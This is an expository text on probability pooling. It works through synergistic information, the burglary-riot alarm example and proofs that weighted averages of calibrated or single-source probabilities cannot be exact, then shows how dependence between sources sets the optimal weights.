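Information theory has its own version of synergy. According to *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012), sources have synergistic information about an outcome if together they specify something about it that none of them specifies alone. The standard example is the exclusive-or. Two people each flip a fair coin, and the event occurs if exactly one coin lands heads. Someone who sees only one coin still gives the event a probability of 1/2, whichever way that coin landed, while someone who sees both knows whether the event occurred. Each coin alone therefore provides zero bits of information about the event, and the two together provide one bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) uses the same example and argues that any reasonable theory of information must allow for this kind of synergy.

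Here the joint probability is 0 or 1 and both single-source probabilities are 1/2, so there is also synergy in the sense of Easwaran and colleagues. But additive synergy is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 and product synergy is −1, the lowest values either can take. If we define the event as the coins matching, the values become +2 and +1, although the coins provide the same amount of information. We therefore cannot infer from the signs of additive and product synergy how much synergistic information there is.

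Burglary and riot together also provide some synergistic information about the alarm. The initial uncertainty about whether it will ring is 0.546 bits. Learning whether there is a burglary removes 0.218 bits on average, and learning whether there is a riot removes 0.085. These add up to 0.303, but learning both removes 0.387. The extra 0.08 bits is also how much we learn about one source from the other, on average, once we know whether the alarm rang. These two quantities are always equal for independent sources, so the dependence behind explaining away is the same thing as the surplus information.

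### A limit on every pooling rule

The two coins also show that no pooling rule can work in every situation. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider two experts who each see one of the coins and always report 1/2. Any rule that uses only the reports must therefore give the same answer whether the event is certain or impossible. The best fixed answer is 1/2, with an expected squared error of 1/4, while anyone who saw both coins would have an error of zero. Adding the base rate as an input does not help, because it is also 1/2.

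The follow-up questions that Frongillo and colleagues propose, such as asking one expert to predict another's report, do not help either. The first expert already knows that the second will say 1/2. They allow only questions that experts can be paid to answer truthfully, with payments that depend on the outcome and on other answers. For example, an expert who predicts a colleague's report could be paid 1 minus the squared error of the prediction. But neither coin on its own changes the probability of the outcome, so an expert who saw heads and an expert who saw tails would have the same best answer to every such question, and the experts have to say what they saw. The positive results in the paper assume that the quantity to predict is a sum of independent signals, which rules out interactions like this one.

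Neyman and Roughgarden avoid the problem by assuming that the sources are substitutes, which means roughly that each extra source is worth less when we already have others. They measure worth by the reduction in expected squared error. By this measure, the alarm narrowly fails the condition. Knowing about burglary removes 47.2% of the variance and knowing about riot removes 17.3%, a total of 64.5%, but knowing about both removes 65.7%. For two independent yes/no sources with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the surplus variance is

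(additive synergy)² × p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)

where additive synergy is the number itself rather than just its sign. For the alarm, this is 0.16 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0013, or 1.2% of the variance. For the two coins, it is 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is all of it. A square cannot be negative, so independent sources never have diminishing returns by this measure. Guarantees that assume substitutes therefore do not cover two independent causes unless their additive synergy is exactly zero.

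### The one free number

How much the single-source probabilities leave open varies a great deal. Suppose we know how often each combination of two yes/no sources occurs, and we also know every single-source probability, including those for no burglary and no riot. For the alarm, the probabilities that each combination occurs and the alarm rings are 0.009, 0.072, 0.045 and 0. We can add some amount m to two of these and subtract it from the other two:

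| | Riot | No riot |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.009 + m | 0.072 − m |
| No burglary | 0.045 − m | 0 + m |

The row and column totals stay the same. Each single-source probability is one of these totals divided by the probability of that row or column, so these probabilities stay the same too. Any other kind of change would alter at least one total, so the single-source probabilities determine everything except m.

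In the alarm example, m must be between 0 and 0.001. A negative m would make the bottom-right entry negative. If m were above 0.001, the probability of a burglary, a riot and an alarm together would exceed 0.01, the probability of a burglary and a riot together. The joint probability is (0.009 + m) / 0.01, so it must be between 0.9 and 1. Additive synergy then ranges from −0.40 to −0.28, so the single-source probabilities are enough to determine its sign in this example.

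For the two coins, the corresponding four numbers are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, and m can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The probability of the event given that both coins land heads can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. At m = 0 the event is that the coins differ, at m = 1/4 it is that they match, and at m = 1/8 it is independent of the coins, yet the reports are the same in all three cases.

To get from single-source probabilities to a joint probability, we have to choose a value of m, usually by assuming something about how the sources work. For example, if we assume that the alarm never rings without a burglary or a riot, m must be 0 and the joint probability must be 0.9. With n yes/no sources, the single-source probabilities leave 2ⁿ − n − 1 numbers to choose, which is 4 for three sources and 1,013 for ten.

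## Why a weighted average cannot represent synergy between independent sources

The single-source probabilities leave one number, m, open. A weighted average gives a joint probability for every case, but for the alarm, no single value of m produces all of them. The four equal-weight averages in the earlier table require m to be about −0.002, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.053, but any one alarm has a single m. Other weights don't help, because the figure for both causes always requires a negative m and the figure for neither always requires a positive one.

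### An average stays between its inputs

Put a weight of α on burglary and 1 − α on riot. When both happen, the average is

0.81α + 0.54(1 − α) = 0.54 + 0.27α

As α goes from 0 to 1, the weighted average rises from 0.54 to 0.81. Reaching the joint probability of 0.9 would require α = 4/3, and therefore a weight of −1/3 on riot. Those weights would give a probability of 1.05 when there is only a burglary and −0.11 when there is only a riot.

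The argument assumes that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that the joint probability lies outside the range of the inputs. It also applies to the median and, for a yes/no event, to an average of log-odds, because both stay within the range of the inputs.

The limit remains even when people give more detailed reports. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider people who start from the same probabilities, learn different things, and then report their probabilities for every possible state of the world. One of their examples has four equally likely states, which we can picture as a ball under one of four cups. One person learns that the ball is not under cup 4, and so gives a probability of 2/3 to it being under an odd-numbered cup. Another learns that it is under cup 1 or cup 4, and gives 1/2. Together they know that it is under cup 1, so the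 event is certain, but no average of their probabilities exceeds 2/3. The average also leaves some probability on cups 2, 3 and 4, although the first person has ruled out cup 4 and the second has ruled out cups 2 and 3.

Baccelli and Stewart prove that averaging full reports with positive weights gives at least one event the wrong probability unless everyone has learned the same thing. One such event is that everything anyone has learned is true. This event has probability 1 given all the information, but an average with positive weights equals 1 only if every person already gives the event probability 1, which requires each person's information to include everyone else's.

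For a single event, the range argument does not rule out a weighted average when the joint probability lies between the inputs. For example, if there is a burglary but no riot, the correct 0.8 is an average of 0.81 and 0.08, with a weight of 0.99 on burglary. If there is a riot but no burglary, the correct 0.5 is an average of 0.05 and 0.54, but the weight on burglary has to be 0.08.

### An average adds effects

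With fixed weights, a riot changes the average by the same amount whether or not there is a burglary. Only the riot term changes, from 0.08 to 0.54, so with equal weights the average rises by 0.23 in both cases. In reality, a riot adds 0.1 to the probability of the alarm if there is a burglary and 0.5 if there isn't.

In general, let N be the average when neither cause is present, let s be the amount that the first cause adds to it, and let t be the amount that the second adds. The average is then N + s with the first cause only, N + t with the second only and N + s + t with both. The two synergy measures follow directly:

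additive synergy = (N + s + t) + N − (N + s) − (N + t) = 0

product synergy = (N + s + t) × N − (N + s) × (N + t) = −st

Additive synergy is therefore always zero. If both causes make the event more likely, s and t are positive, so product synergy is negative. For the alarm with equal weights, s is 0.38 and t is 0.23, so product synergy is −0.087. The true value of both measures is −0.4.

An average of two causes that each promote an event therefore implies that they explain each other away once the event has occurred. For the alarm, the averaged model gets the direction right but gives too small an effect. Once the alarm has rung, news of a riot should lower the probability of a burglary from 0.64 to 0.17, but the averaged model lowers it only from 0.37 to 0.20. For combustion, where the two causes can instead be evidence for each other, an averaged model would also get the direction wrong.

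This argument rules out an exact fit for any formula that adds up one term per source, whenever the true additive synergy is not zero. The weights need not be positive or sum to one, and the numbers in the tables need not be single-source probabilities. The grouped version by Dagum and Galper avoids the problem only for sources that share a term.

A weighted average can be wrong even when the effects add, as they do in the earlier example, where the event has probability 0.5 with neither cause, 0.7 with either one and 0.9 with both. If the causes are independent and each is present half the time, someone who knows only that one cause is present gives the event a probability of 0.8, halfway between 0.7 and 0.9. When both causes are present, both single-source probabilities are 0.8, so their weighted average is also 0.8, but the joint probability is 0.9.

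### An average contradicts its own inputs

Suppose someone who knows that a burglary occurred, but not whether a riot did, assigns the alarm a probability of 0.81. They plan to find out about the riot and then take the equal-weight average. The average will be 0.675 if there is a riot, which has probability 0.1, and 0.445 if there is none, which has probability 0.9. Its expected value is 0.468, and both possible values are below 0.81. The person can therefore foresee becoming much less confident whatever they learn, so either the 0.81 or the plan is wrong.

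Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, proved a theorem about this kind of inconsistency. Each expert in their setup shares your initial beliefs but has learned something more, so you would adopt that expert's probability if it were the only one you heard. If you hear two such experts, you may still be unsure how to combine their probabilities.

The experts can be data sources as well as people. In an example from the same paper, an insurance broker knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, and wants the probability for Mr Smith, a 42-year-old travelling salesman. The actuarial tables do not classify drivers by age and occupation together. Each percentage is a probability based on one source, and the theorem limits how the broker can combine such figures across all the insured drivers.

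Let p₁ be the probability of the event given the first source alone, and p₂ the probability given the second source alone. Both vary with what the sources say, which we can call X₁ and X₂. E stands for an expected value, so E[p₂ | X₁] is the value of p₂ that someone expects who knows only what the first source says. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that the joint probability is αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ in every case, with α strictly between 0 and 1.
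2. Averaging the joint probability over everything the second source might say must give back the probability based on the first source alone. So p₁ = αp₁ + (1 − α)E[p₂ | X₁].
3. Solving this gives E[p₂ | X₁] = p₁. The same reasoning with the sources swapped gives E[p₁ | X₂] = p₂.
4. Multiply the first of these equations by p₁ and average over X₁, which gives E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁²]. In the same way, the second gives E[p₁p₂] = E[p₂²].
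5. Therefore E[(p₁ − p₂)²] = E[p₁²] − 2E[p₁p₂] + E[p₂²] = 0. A square is never negative, so p₁ and p₂ must be equal in every case that can occur.

A weighted average is therefore exact only if the sources always agree, as two people who watch the same coin flip do, and in that case averaging changes nothing. If the sources are independent, what the first source reports has no bearing on p₂, so E[p₂ | X₁] is the base rate. By step 3, p₁ must then equal the base rate whatever the first source reports, and likewise for p₂. So an average of independent sources is exact only if neither source alone provides any information about the event.

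### Giving the base rate a weight

The average does not depend on the base rate, which determines whether each piece of evidence in the broker's example counts for or against Mr Smith. If 8% of all insured drivers have an accident each year, his age and occupation both count against him. If 20% do, both count in his favour. The equal-weight average is 14.5% in either case.

An obvious repair is to include the base rate, b, as a third term:

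joint probability = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₀b

The three weights sum to one. If they are all positive, this is still an average, and it makes matters worse. Averaging over what the second source might say, as in step 2, now gives

E[p₂ | X₁] − b = λ(p₁ − b), where λ = (1 − α₁)/α₂

Since 1 − α₁ = α₂ + α₀, a positive α₀ makes λ greater than 1, so the second source must on average be further from the base rate than the first. Swapping the sources gives a second factor, μ = (1 − α₂)/α₁, which is also greater than 1, so the first source must on average be further from the base rate than the second.

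These two requirements conflict. If we multiply each equation by the departure on its right-hand side and average, we find that the covariance of p₁ and p₂ equals both λ times the variance of p₁ and μ times the variance of p₂. The square of the covariance is therefore λμ times the product of the variances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this square cannot exceed the product of the variances, but λμ is greater than 1. Both variances must then be zero, so both sources always report the base rate.

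If the sources are independent and both informative, we can solve for the weights. What one source says doesn't change what we expect from the other, so λ and μ are both zero. This makes α₁ and α₂ equal to 1 and α₀ equal to −1:

joint probability = p₁ + p₂ − b

Dawid and colleagues explain that p₁ and p₂ both include the base rate, so adding them counts it twice and we have to subtract it once. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the base rate is 0.7, and two sources at 0.8 give 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9, which is correct. If age and occupation are independent and their effects add, the formula gives 21% for Mr Smith when the base rate is 8% and 9% when it is 20%.

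The formula's weights on departures from the base rate sum to two, while those of a plain average sum to one. If the sources are partly dependent and both deserve positive weight, the weights in an exact linear formula must sum to more than one.

For the alarm, the formula gives 0.81 + 0.54 − 0.126 = 1.224 when both causes are present, which is too large to be a probability. No other linear formula could be exact for independent informative sources, so none is exact for the alarm. This is because a sum of separate terms has no additive synergy, as found earlier, while the alarm has an additive synergy of −0.4.

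| Case | Joint probability | Equal-weight average | p₁ + p₂ − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.9 | 0.675 | 1.224 |
| Burglary only | 0.8 | 0.445 | 0.764 |
| Riot only | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.464 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.065 | 0.004 |

Even so, the formula is much closer than the average in the three cases that make up 99% of nights. Its mean squared error over all nights is 0.0013, compared with 0.019 for equal weights. Even the best possible weight on burglary, 0.73, only reduces the average's error to 0.015. That weight is also burglary's scaled share of the explained variance. An impossible probability in a rare case can therefore add less error than an average that is too moderate every night, though a practical system would still have to handle the 1.224.

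### Who proved what

Dawid and colleagues credit Genest and Schervish (1985) and Singpurwalla (1988) with noticing earlier that the weights cannot all be strictly positive. They also point out that much of the literature omits the base-rate term, an omission that is coherent only if at least one expert adds nothing to what the other says.

The result reached philosophers mainly through a 2018 paper by Bradley, who concluded that averaging is compatible with Bayesian updating only when the experts always give the same report. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error in Bradley's paper that invalidates its main result. One step in the proof certainly fails, because it allows the base rate to have a weight and still infers that E[p₂ | X₁] = p₁. With a weight on the base rate, the correct equation is the one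 above containing λ, which agrees with Bradley's only if that weight is zero or the first source always reports the base rate.

Despite the error, the impossibility result still holds for averages with strictly positive weights. Baccelli and Stewart note that Dawid and Mortera still accept it, and the 1995 paper had proved it by a different method. The result does not rule out every linear formula, since p₁ + p₂ − b is linear and sometimes exact.

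### Averaging calibrated forecasts

A combined forecast can be useful without equaling the joint probability. For example, a forecaster who always reports the base rate is calibrated despite ignoring all the evidence. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself, unless the forecasts are identical or one of them has all the weight.

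For two forecasts the proof takes a few lines. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let c = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ be the average. Among all the occasions on which a calibrated forecaster says 0.3, Y is 1 on 30% of them. It follows that E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²], and the same holds for p₂. For the average, this gives

E[Yc] = αE[p₁²] + (1 − α)E[p₂²]

Squaring c and collecting terms gives

E[c²] = αE[p₁²] + (1 − α)E[p₂²] − α(1 − α)E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

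If c were calibrated, these two quantities would be equal. But the first exceeds the second by α(1 − α)E[(p₁ − p₂)²], which is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree. The proof holds however the sources are related, including when they are independent.

A positive gap also means that the average is underconfident. The event tends to happen more often than the average predicts when the average is high, and less often when it is low. In the alarm example, the alarm rings on 80% of the nights when the equal-weight average is 44.5%, and never on the nights when it is 6.5%. A straight line fitted to how often the event happens at each value of the average has a slope of 2, as it does for any two independent, informative and calibrated sources with equal weights.

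Hora had proved a similar result in 2004 for forecasters who each give a probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended it to any number of forecasts and to yes/no events, counts and continuous quantities. They look at the fraction of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual outcome. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The fraction for an averaged distribution is the average of the separate fractions, and averaging two variables with the same variance gives a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated. The outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the averaged distribution too often, which means it is too wide.

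Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is 15 degrees plus independent effects of the wind and the clouds, each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. One forecaster knows the effect of the wind and the other knows the effect of the clouds. Someone with both forecasters' information would know the temperature exactly, but each forecaster alone correctly gives a distribution with a variance of 4. The equal-weight average of their distributions has a variance of 6, on average, because it also includes the disagreement between the two forecasters. Yet the mean squared error of its mean is only 2.

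Averaging is popular even though it makes good forecasts underconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest this is because the forecasts people combine are often overconfident, so the extra width helps. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) reports this problem in weather forecasting, where the spread of a set of model runs tends to be too small. This is a good practical reason to average, but averaging corrects overconfidence only when the forecasts disagree. If two overconfident forecasters both say 95%, the average is still 95%. When the forecasts are sound, a further transformation can correct the average's underconfidence.

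### Defences of averaging

Defenders of averaging can give up fixed weights. Steele's *Testimony as evidence* (2012) defends averaging against an earlier objection from Bradley, but finds that this defense requires an extremely nuanced interpretation of the weights. The paper then proposes a requirement for the parameters of any shortcut for updating beliefs, and concludes that averaging in its standard form does not meet it.

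Letting the weights change with the reports would help in some cases. A weight of 0.99 on burglary gives the right probability for the alarm when there is only a burglary, and a weight of 0.08 gives the right one when there is only a riot. But we had to know the joint probabilities already to find these weights, and no weights between 0 and 1 work when both causes are present or neither is.

This is true of independent sources in general. Let q be the joint probability. Expanding both sides and using the fact that q averages out to p₁ given the first source, and to p₂ given the second, shows that for independent sources

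E[(q − p₁)(q − p₂)] = E[(q − (p₁ + p₂ − b))²]

Two independent sources that are both informative must show synergy in at least one case, and in that case no weighted average of p₁ and p₂ is right, whatever the weights. To see why, suppose there were no synergy, so that q always lay between p₁ and p₂ or equaled one of them. Then the product on the left of the equation would never be positive, and since the square on the right is never negative, both sides would have to be zero. In every case, q would equal p₁ + p₂ − b and would also equal either p₁ or p₂, so the other probability would equal the base rate b. But if the sources are independent and both informative, p₁ and p₂ sometimes both differ from b in the same case. For the alarm, both sides of the equation are 0.0013.

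If one weight may be negative, a weighted average of two different reports can equal any number. But when the reports agree, their average equals the shared value whatever the weights, so it cannot equal a joint probability that differs from that value, such as the probability of two heads from separate flips of the coin.

Another defence of averaging is that the average may be meant as a compromise rather than an inference. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members use only when they speak or act for the group, from a consensus, which every member adopts as their own opinion. If three members of a climate panel put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the panel can report 0.5 without any of them changing their mind. Averaging also treats each event separately, so whoever sets the agenda cannot manipulate the panel's probability of snow by adding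 a question about hail.

This is a reasonable defence of a procedure, and it is strongest when the members have already shared all their information. Any remaining differences then come from how they interpret the same evidence, and agreement among them is not further evidence. But if private evidence has separately raised each member's probability to 0.9, Dietrich and List accept that the group's probability should be above 0.9. The defence also gives little support for averaging inside a Bayesian network. Fair representation is not a concern for events such as a burglary and a riot, whose probabilities are combined only to predict the alarm.

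A weighted average is exactly the right inference in one situation, when one of several models is true and we don't know which. The probability of the event is then the average of its probabilities under each model, weighted by the probability that each model is true. Bayesian model averaging is based on this idea. Raftery and colleagues apply it to weather forecasts by combining distributions centred on the individual bias-corrected forecasts.

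Suppose an installer connected the alarm to either a burglary detector or a riot detector, and we think the two connections are equally likely. For any single night, this is the same as the lottery in the mixture reading. If both a burglary and a riot occur, the probability that the alarm rings is 0.675, which is the equal-weight average.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 0.81 and 0.54 are no longer single-source probabilities. As with the lottery, someone who knows only of a burglary should give a probability of 0.468, because the alarm may be responding to riots. Someone who knows only of a riot should give 0.333. The joint probability is 0.468 + 0.333 − 0.126 = 0.675, as the formula for independent sources requires. This is higher than either single-source probability, so there is still synergy.

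In a model built by averaging, the right input for burglary is therefore how often the alarm rings after a burglary if burglaries are what it responds to. Records of how often alarms ring after burglaries give the single-source probability instead, and averaging those probabilities would apply the weights twice. For the installer's alarm, this would turn 0.468 and 0.333 into about 0.40, when the right answer is 0.675.

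## How dependence between sources changes the right weights

In the alarm example so far, burglary and riot are independent. Dagum and Galper also describe two versions in which the two events are dependent. In one, a riot causes vandalism, which can lead to burglary. In the other, the verdict in a high-profile trial makes both a riot and a burglary more likely. Dagum and Galper use Wellman and Henrion's term "intercausal dependence" for any dependence between the causes of one event, whether direct or due to a shared influence.

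### The alarm with dependent causes

Suppose a burglary and a riot each still have probability 0.1, but each has probability 0.9 if the other occurs. The alarm responds to them as before.

| Case | Probability of the case | Probability that the alarm rings | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.875 |
| Burglary only | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.449 |
| Riot only | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.433 |
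| Neither | 0.89 | 0 | 0.007 |

The base rate is now 0.094, and the single-source probabilities are

P(alarm | burglary) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89

P(alarm | riot) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

The joint probability is still 0.9, higher than the probability from either source alone, but the average is now only 0.025 below it. Someone who hears of a burglary already expects a riot, so news of the riot adds little. Over all nights, the mean squared error of the equal-weight average falls from 0.019 to 0.0014.

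Most of the remaining error comes from nights with a burglary and no riot, when the average is 0.449 and the right answer is 0.8. Dependence has not changed how the alarm works, and its additive synergy is still −0.4. But exactly one cause is present on only 2% of nights, compared with 18% when the causes were independent.

A shared cause can produce the same table. Suppose an unpopular verdict has probability 1/9. After such a verdict, a burglary and a riot occur independently, each with probability 0.9, and neither occurs without such a verdict. Each cause then has probability 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1, and both occur with probability 1/9 × 0.81 = 0.09. A forecaster who has not heard the verdict can ignore the difference between the two versions.

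To measure how far the average falls short, we can put equal weights on the two departures from the base rate and let the total weight w vary:

pooled probability = b + w × (average of p₁ and p₂ − b)

A total weight of 1 gives the plain average. The next table shows the total weight that gives exactly 0.9 when both causes are present, for different strengths of dependence. The last column shows the corresponding total weight for log-odds instead of probabilities.

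| P(burglary given riot) | P(alarm given burglary) | P(alarm given riot) | Average | Total weight, probabilities | Total weight, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.675 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.725 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.825 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.875 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

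The right total weight also depends on what the forecaster already knows. Someone who has heard the unpopular verdict starts from a base rate of 0.846. The single-source probabilities are still 0.89 and 0.86, and the joint probability is still 0.9. But burglary and riot are now independent, because the verdict explained their dependence and this forecaster has already taken it into account. The total weight therefore has to be 1.86.

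### A formula for the total weight

These totals fit only the case when both causes are present. A forecaster who must use one set of weights for all cases can instead choose the weights that minimise the mean squared error.

Take n calibrated sources whose probabilities all have the same variance V, and suppose that every pair has correlation ρ. By symmetry, each source gets the same weight, β:

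pooled probability = b + β × (sum of the n departures from b)

1. At the best β, the error that remains is uncorrelated with each source's departure. Otherwise, adjusting β would reduce the error further.
2. The event must therefore have the same covariance with a source's departure as the pooled probability does.
3. For the event, this covariance is V, because the source is calibrated.
4. For the pooled probability, it is β × [V + (n − 1)ρV], where the first term comes from the source itself and the second from the other n − 1.
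5. Setting the two equal gives β = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so

total weight = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Limit for many sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total weight falls from n for uncorrelated sources to 1 for identical ones. It falls fastest when the correlation is near zero. With 20 sources, a correlation of 0.1 cuts it by about two thirds. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore a much bigger mistake than estimating the correlation as 0.6 when it is 0.5.

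The total weight is also the number of independent sources that the n dependent ones are worth. One source alone explains V of the event's variance, and the pooled probability with these weights explains nβV. The variances explained by independent sources add up, so nβ independent sources would explain the same amount. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, gives similar results, in which m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, with k no larger than m. Some of these results give k exactly, and others give only bounds on it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependence can make the value of each further source fall rapidly. With a correlation of 0.5, the second source adds a third as much as the first, the tenth adds less than 2% as much, and no number of sources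 is worth more than two independent ones.

For the dependent alarm, the correlation between the two sources is 0.89, so the formula gives a total weight of 1.06. The formula applies to equally informative sources, which these nearly are. For the independent alarm, it gives a total weight of 2, not the 1.41 in the earlier table. This is the rule p₁ + p₂ − b again, which has the smallest mean squared error of any linear rule but overshoots when both causes are present.

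### Which correlation matters

This formula uses the correlation between the sources' probabilities over all occasions, whether or not the event occurs. For log-odds, the relevant correlation is the one that remains once the outcome is known.

Suppose each source's evidence, measured as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, follows a normal distribution. Its variance is the same whether or not the event occurs, and its mean is positive if the event occurs and equally far below zero if it does not. Let c be the correlation between any two sources' evidence given the outcome. Then the correct joint log-odds are

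base-rate log-odds + (sum of the n log likelihood ratios) / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The total weight is n / (1 + (n − 1)c), the same expression with a different correlation in it.

For two separate flips of the earlier coin, the correct total weight differs between the probability and log-odds scales. The covariance between the flips is 1/36 and the variance of each is 1/4, so their correlation is 1/9. The total weight on the probability scale is therefore 2 / (1 + 1/9) = 1.8. After two heads, each source is 1/6 above the base rate of 1/2, so the pooled probability is 1/2 + 1.8 × 1/6 = 0.8, which is correct. Given the kind of coin, the flips are independent, so the total weight on the log-odds scale is 2, which also gives 0.8. Using 2 on the probability scale would give 0.83, and using 1.8 on the log-odds scale would give 0.78.

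For burglary and riot, a single correlation given the outcome is not enough, because the two causes depend on each other differently when the alarm rings and when it is silent. The exact correction for any two findings is

joint likelihood ratio = first ratio × second ratio × a₁ / a₀

Here a₁ is how often the two findings occur together when the event happens, divided by how often they would if they were independent given the event. a₀ is the same ratio when the event does not happen. For the independent alarm, a₁ is 0.26, because the causes explain each other away, and a₀ is 1. This is why the total on the log-odds scale is 1.51 and not 2, even though the causes are independent. For the dependent alarm, a₁ is 0.99 but a₀ is 53, because a burglary usually comes with a riot when the alarm is silent. Simply multiplying the two likelihood ratios would then overstate the evidence by a factor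 of 53.

### Shared and private information

When two experts' reports are correlated, it is usually because the experts know some of the same things. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) describes three interns whose predictions are independent. One intern reports only to the first expert, one only to the second, and one to both. Each expert adds up the predictions they receive, and a decision-maker sees only the two totals.

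Suppose the three interns' predictions are equally informative, each with a variance of 1. The experts then share half of what each of them knows, so the correlation between them is 0.5 and each expert should get a weight of 2/3.

| Rule | Weight on each private piece | Weight on the shared piece | Mean squared distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with access to the interns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
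| Equal-weight average | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best weights on the two experts | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0.33 |

Satopää points out that averages fail because they give private information too little weight. They give shared information exactly the weight it should have, so it is not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that they count it too many times. The best linear rule does give shared information too much weight, because any weight on an expert applies to everything that expert knows, and the gain from weighting private information more heavily exceeds the loss from overweighting shared information.

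An average should therefore work well when the sources share almost all their evidence. Satopää's example is the 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair in 1906. They were all looking at the same ox, and their mean guess of 1,197 pounds was one pound too low. Their guesses presumably differed because they made different errors in judging the same evidence, and averaging cancels errors of that kind.

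The best weights are right on average over many occasions, but not necessarily on each one. Suppose two people each saw ten tosses of a bent coin and each counted six heads, and five of the tosses were the same for both. If those five included two heads, the two people together saw ten heads in fifteen tosses, or 67%. If all five were heads, they saw seven in fifteen, or 47%. Both people report 60% and the overlap is five tosses in either case, but the combined frequency is above their reports in the first case and below them in the second.

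Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, conclude that a group should combine its evidence rather than its probabilities. In one of their examples, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses with 30 heads, Beatrice has seen 10 with 3 heads, and both put the probability of heads at 0.3. If they saw no tosses in common, the group has 33 heads in 110 tosses. Otherwise, it has to subtract the duplicates. Combining the evidence is the best solution when people can compare notes, as two doctors can when both have taken a patient's temperature. When only the probabilities are available, Babic and colleagues offer their method as a benchmark for judging which combinations are reasonable, rather than as a procedure for computing one.

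A source can also depend on the person who consults it. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines three equally successful horseplayers who all give a horse called Judy's Lightning a probability of 0.8. The first two both judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, while the third uses a mathematical system. The first player wants to know how to respond to the other two, and Mulligan recommends a rule from Genest and Schervish:

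new probability = own probability + sum of [weight × (report − expected report)]

The first player expected the second to say 0.8, so that report changes nothing. Few horses have such a high chance of winning, so the first player expected the third to say a lower number, perhaps 0.4. With a weight of 0.3 on the third player, the new probability is 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.92. The expected report of 0.4 and the weight of 0.3 are Mulligan's guesses, but the rule correctly accounts for dependence through the expected report. If the third player's information were independent of the first player's, the expected report would be the base rate, and the rule would again weight departures from the base rate.

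Mulligan prefers this rule to Upco, the multiplicative rule of Easwaran and colleagues, under which the first player would rise to 0.94 after hearing from either of the others. Easwaran and colleagues had suggested giving each peer an exponent, such as 1/2 each for two perfectly correlated peers. Mulligan objects that exponents can give absurd results, for example when someone at 0.4 hears 0.7 from a superior with an exponent of 2 and moves to 0.78. But that exponent is above 1 because it represents greater competence, whereas positive dependence calls for exponents below 1. For two perfectly correlated peers, the formula for log-odds also gives 1/2 each.

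### When the weaker source needs a negative weight

If two calibrated sources are not equally informative, their weights differ. Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of their probabilities and C the covariance. The derivation used for equal sources now gives two equations, one for each source, and the solution, which Satopää also states, is

β₁ = V₂(V₁ − C) / (V₁V₂ − C²)

β₂ = V₁(V₂ − C) / (V₁V₂ − C²)

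Let the second source be the weaker one, so that V₂ is smaller than V₁. If C is zero, both weights are 1. As C rises, the weaker source's weight falls, reaching zero when C equals V₂. This happens, for example, when the weaker source knows nothing that the stronger one does not. If C is larger still, the weaker source's weight is negative. In terms of correlation, the weight is negative when

correlation > standard deviation of the weaker source's probabilities / standard deviation of the stronger source's probabilities

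Adding the two weights and rearranging gives

total weight = 1 + (V₁ − C)(V₂ − C) / (V₁V₂ − C²)

The weights sum to more than 1 when both are positive and to less than 1 when one is negative. The same formulas hold for normally distributed evidence on the log-odds scale, using variances and covariances conditional on the outcome.

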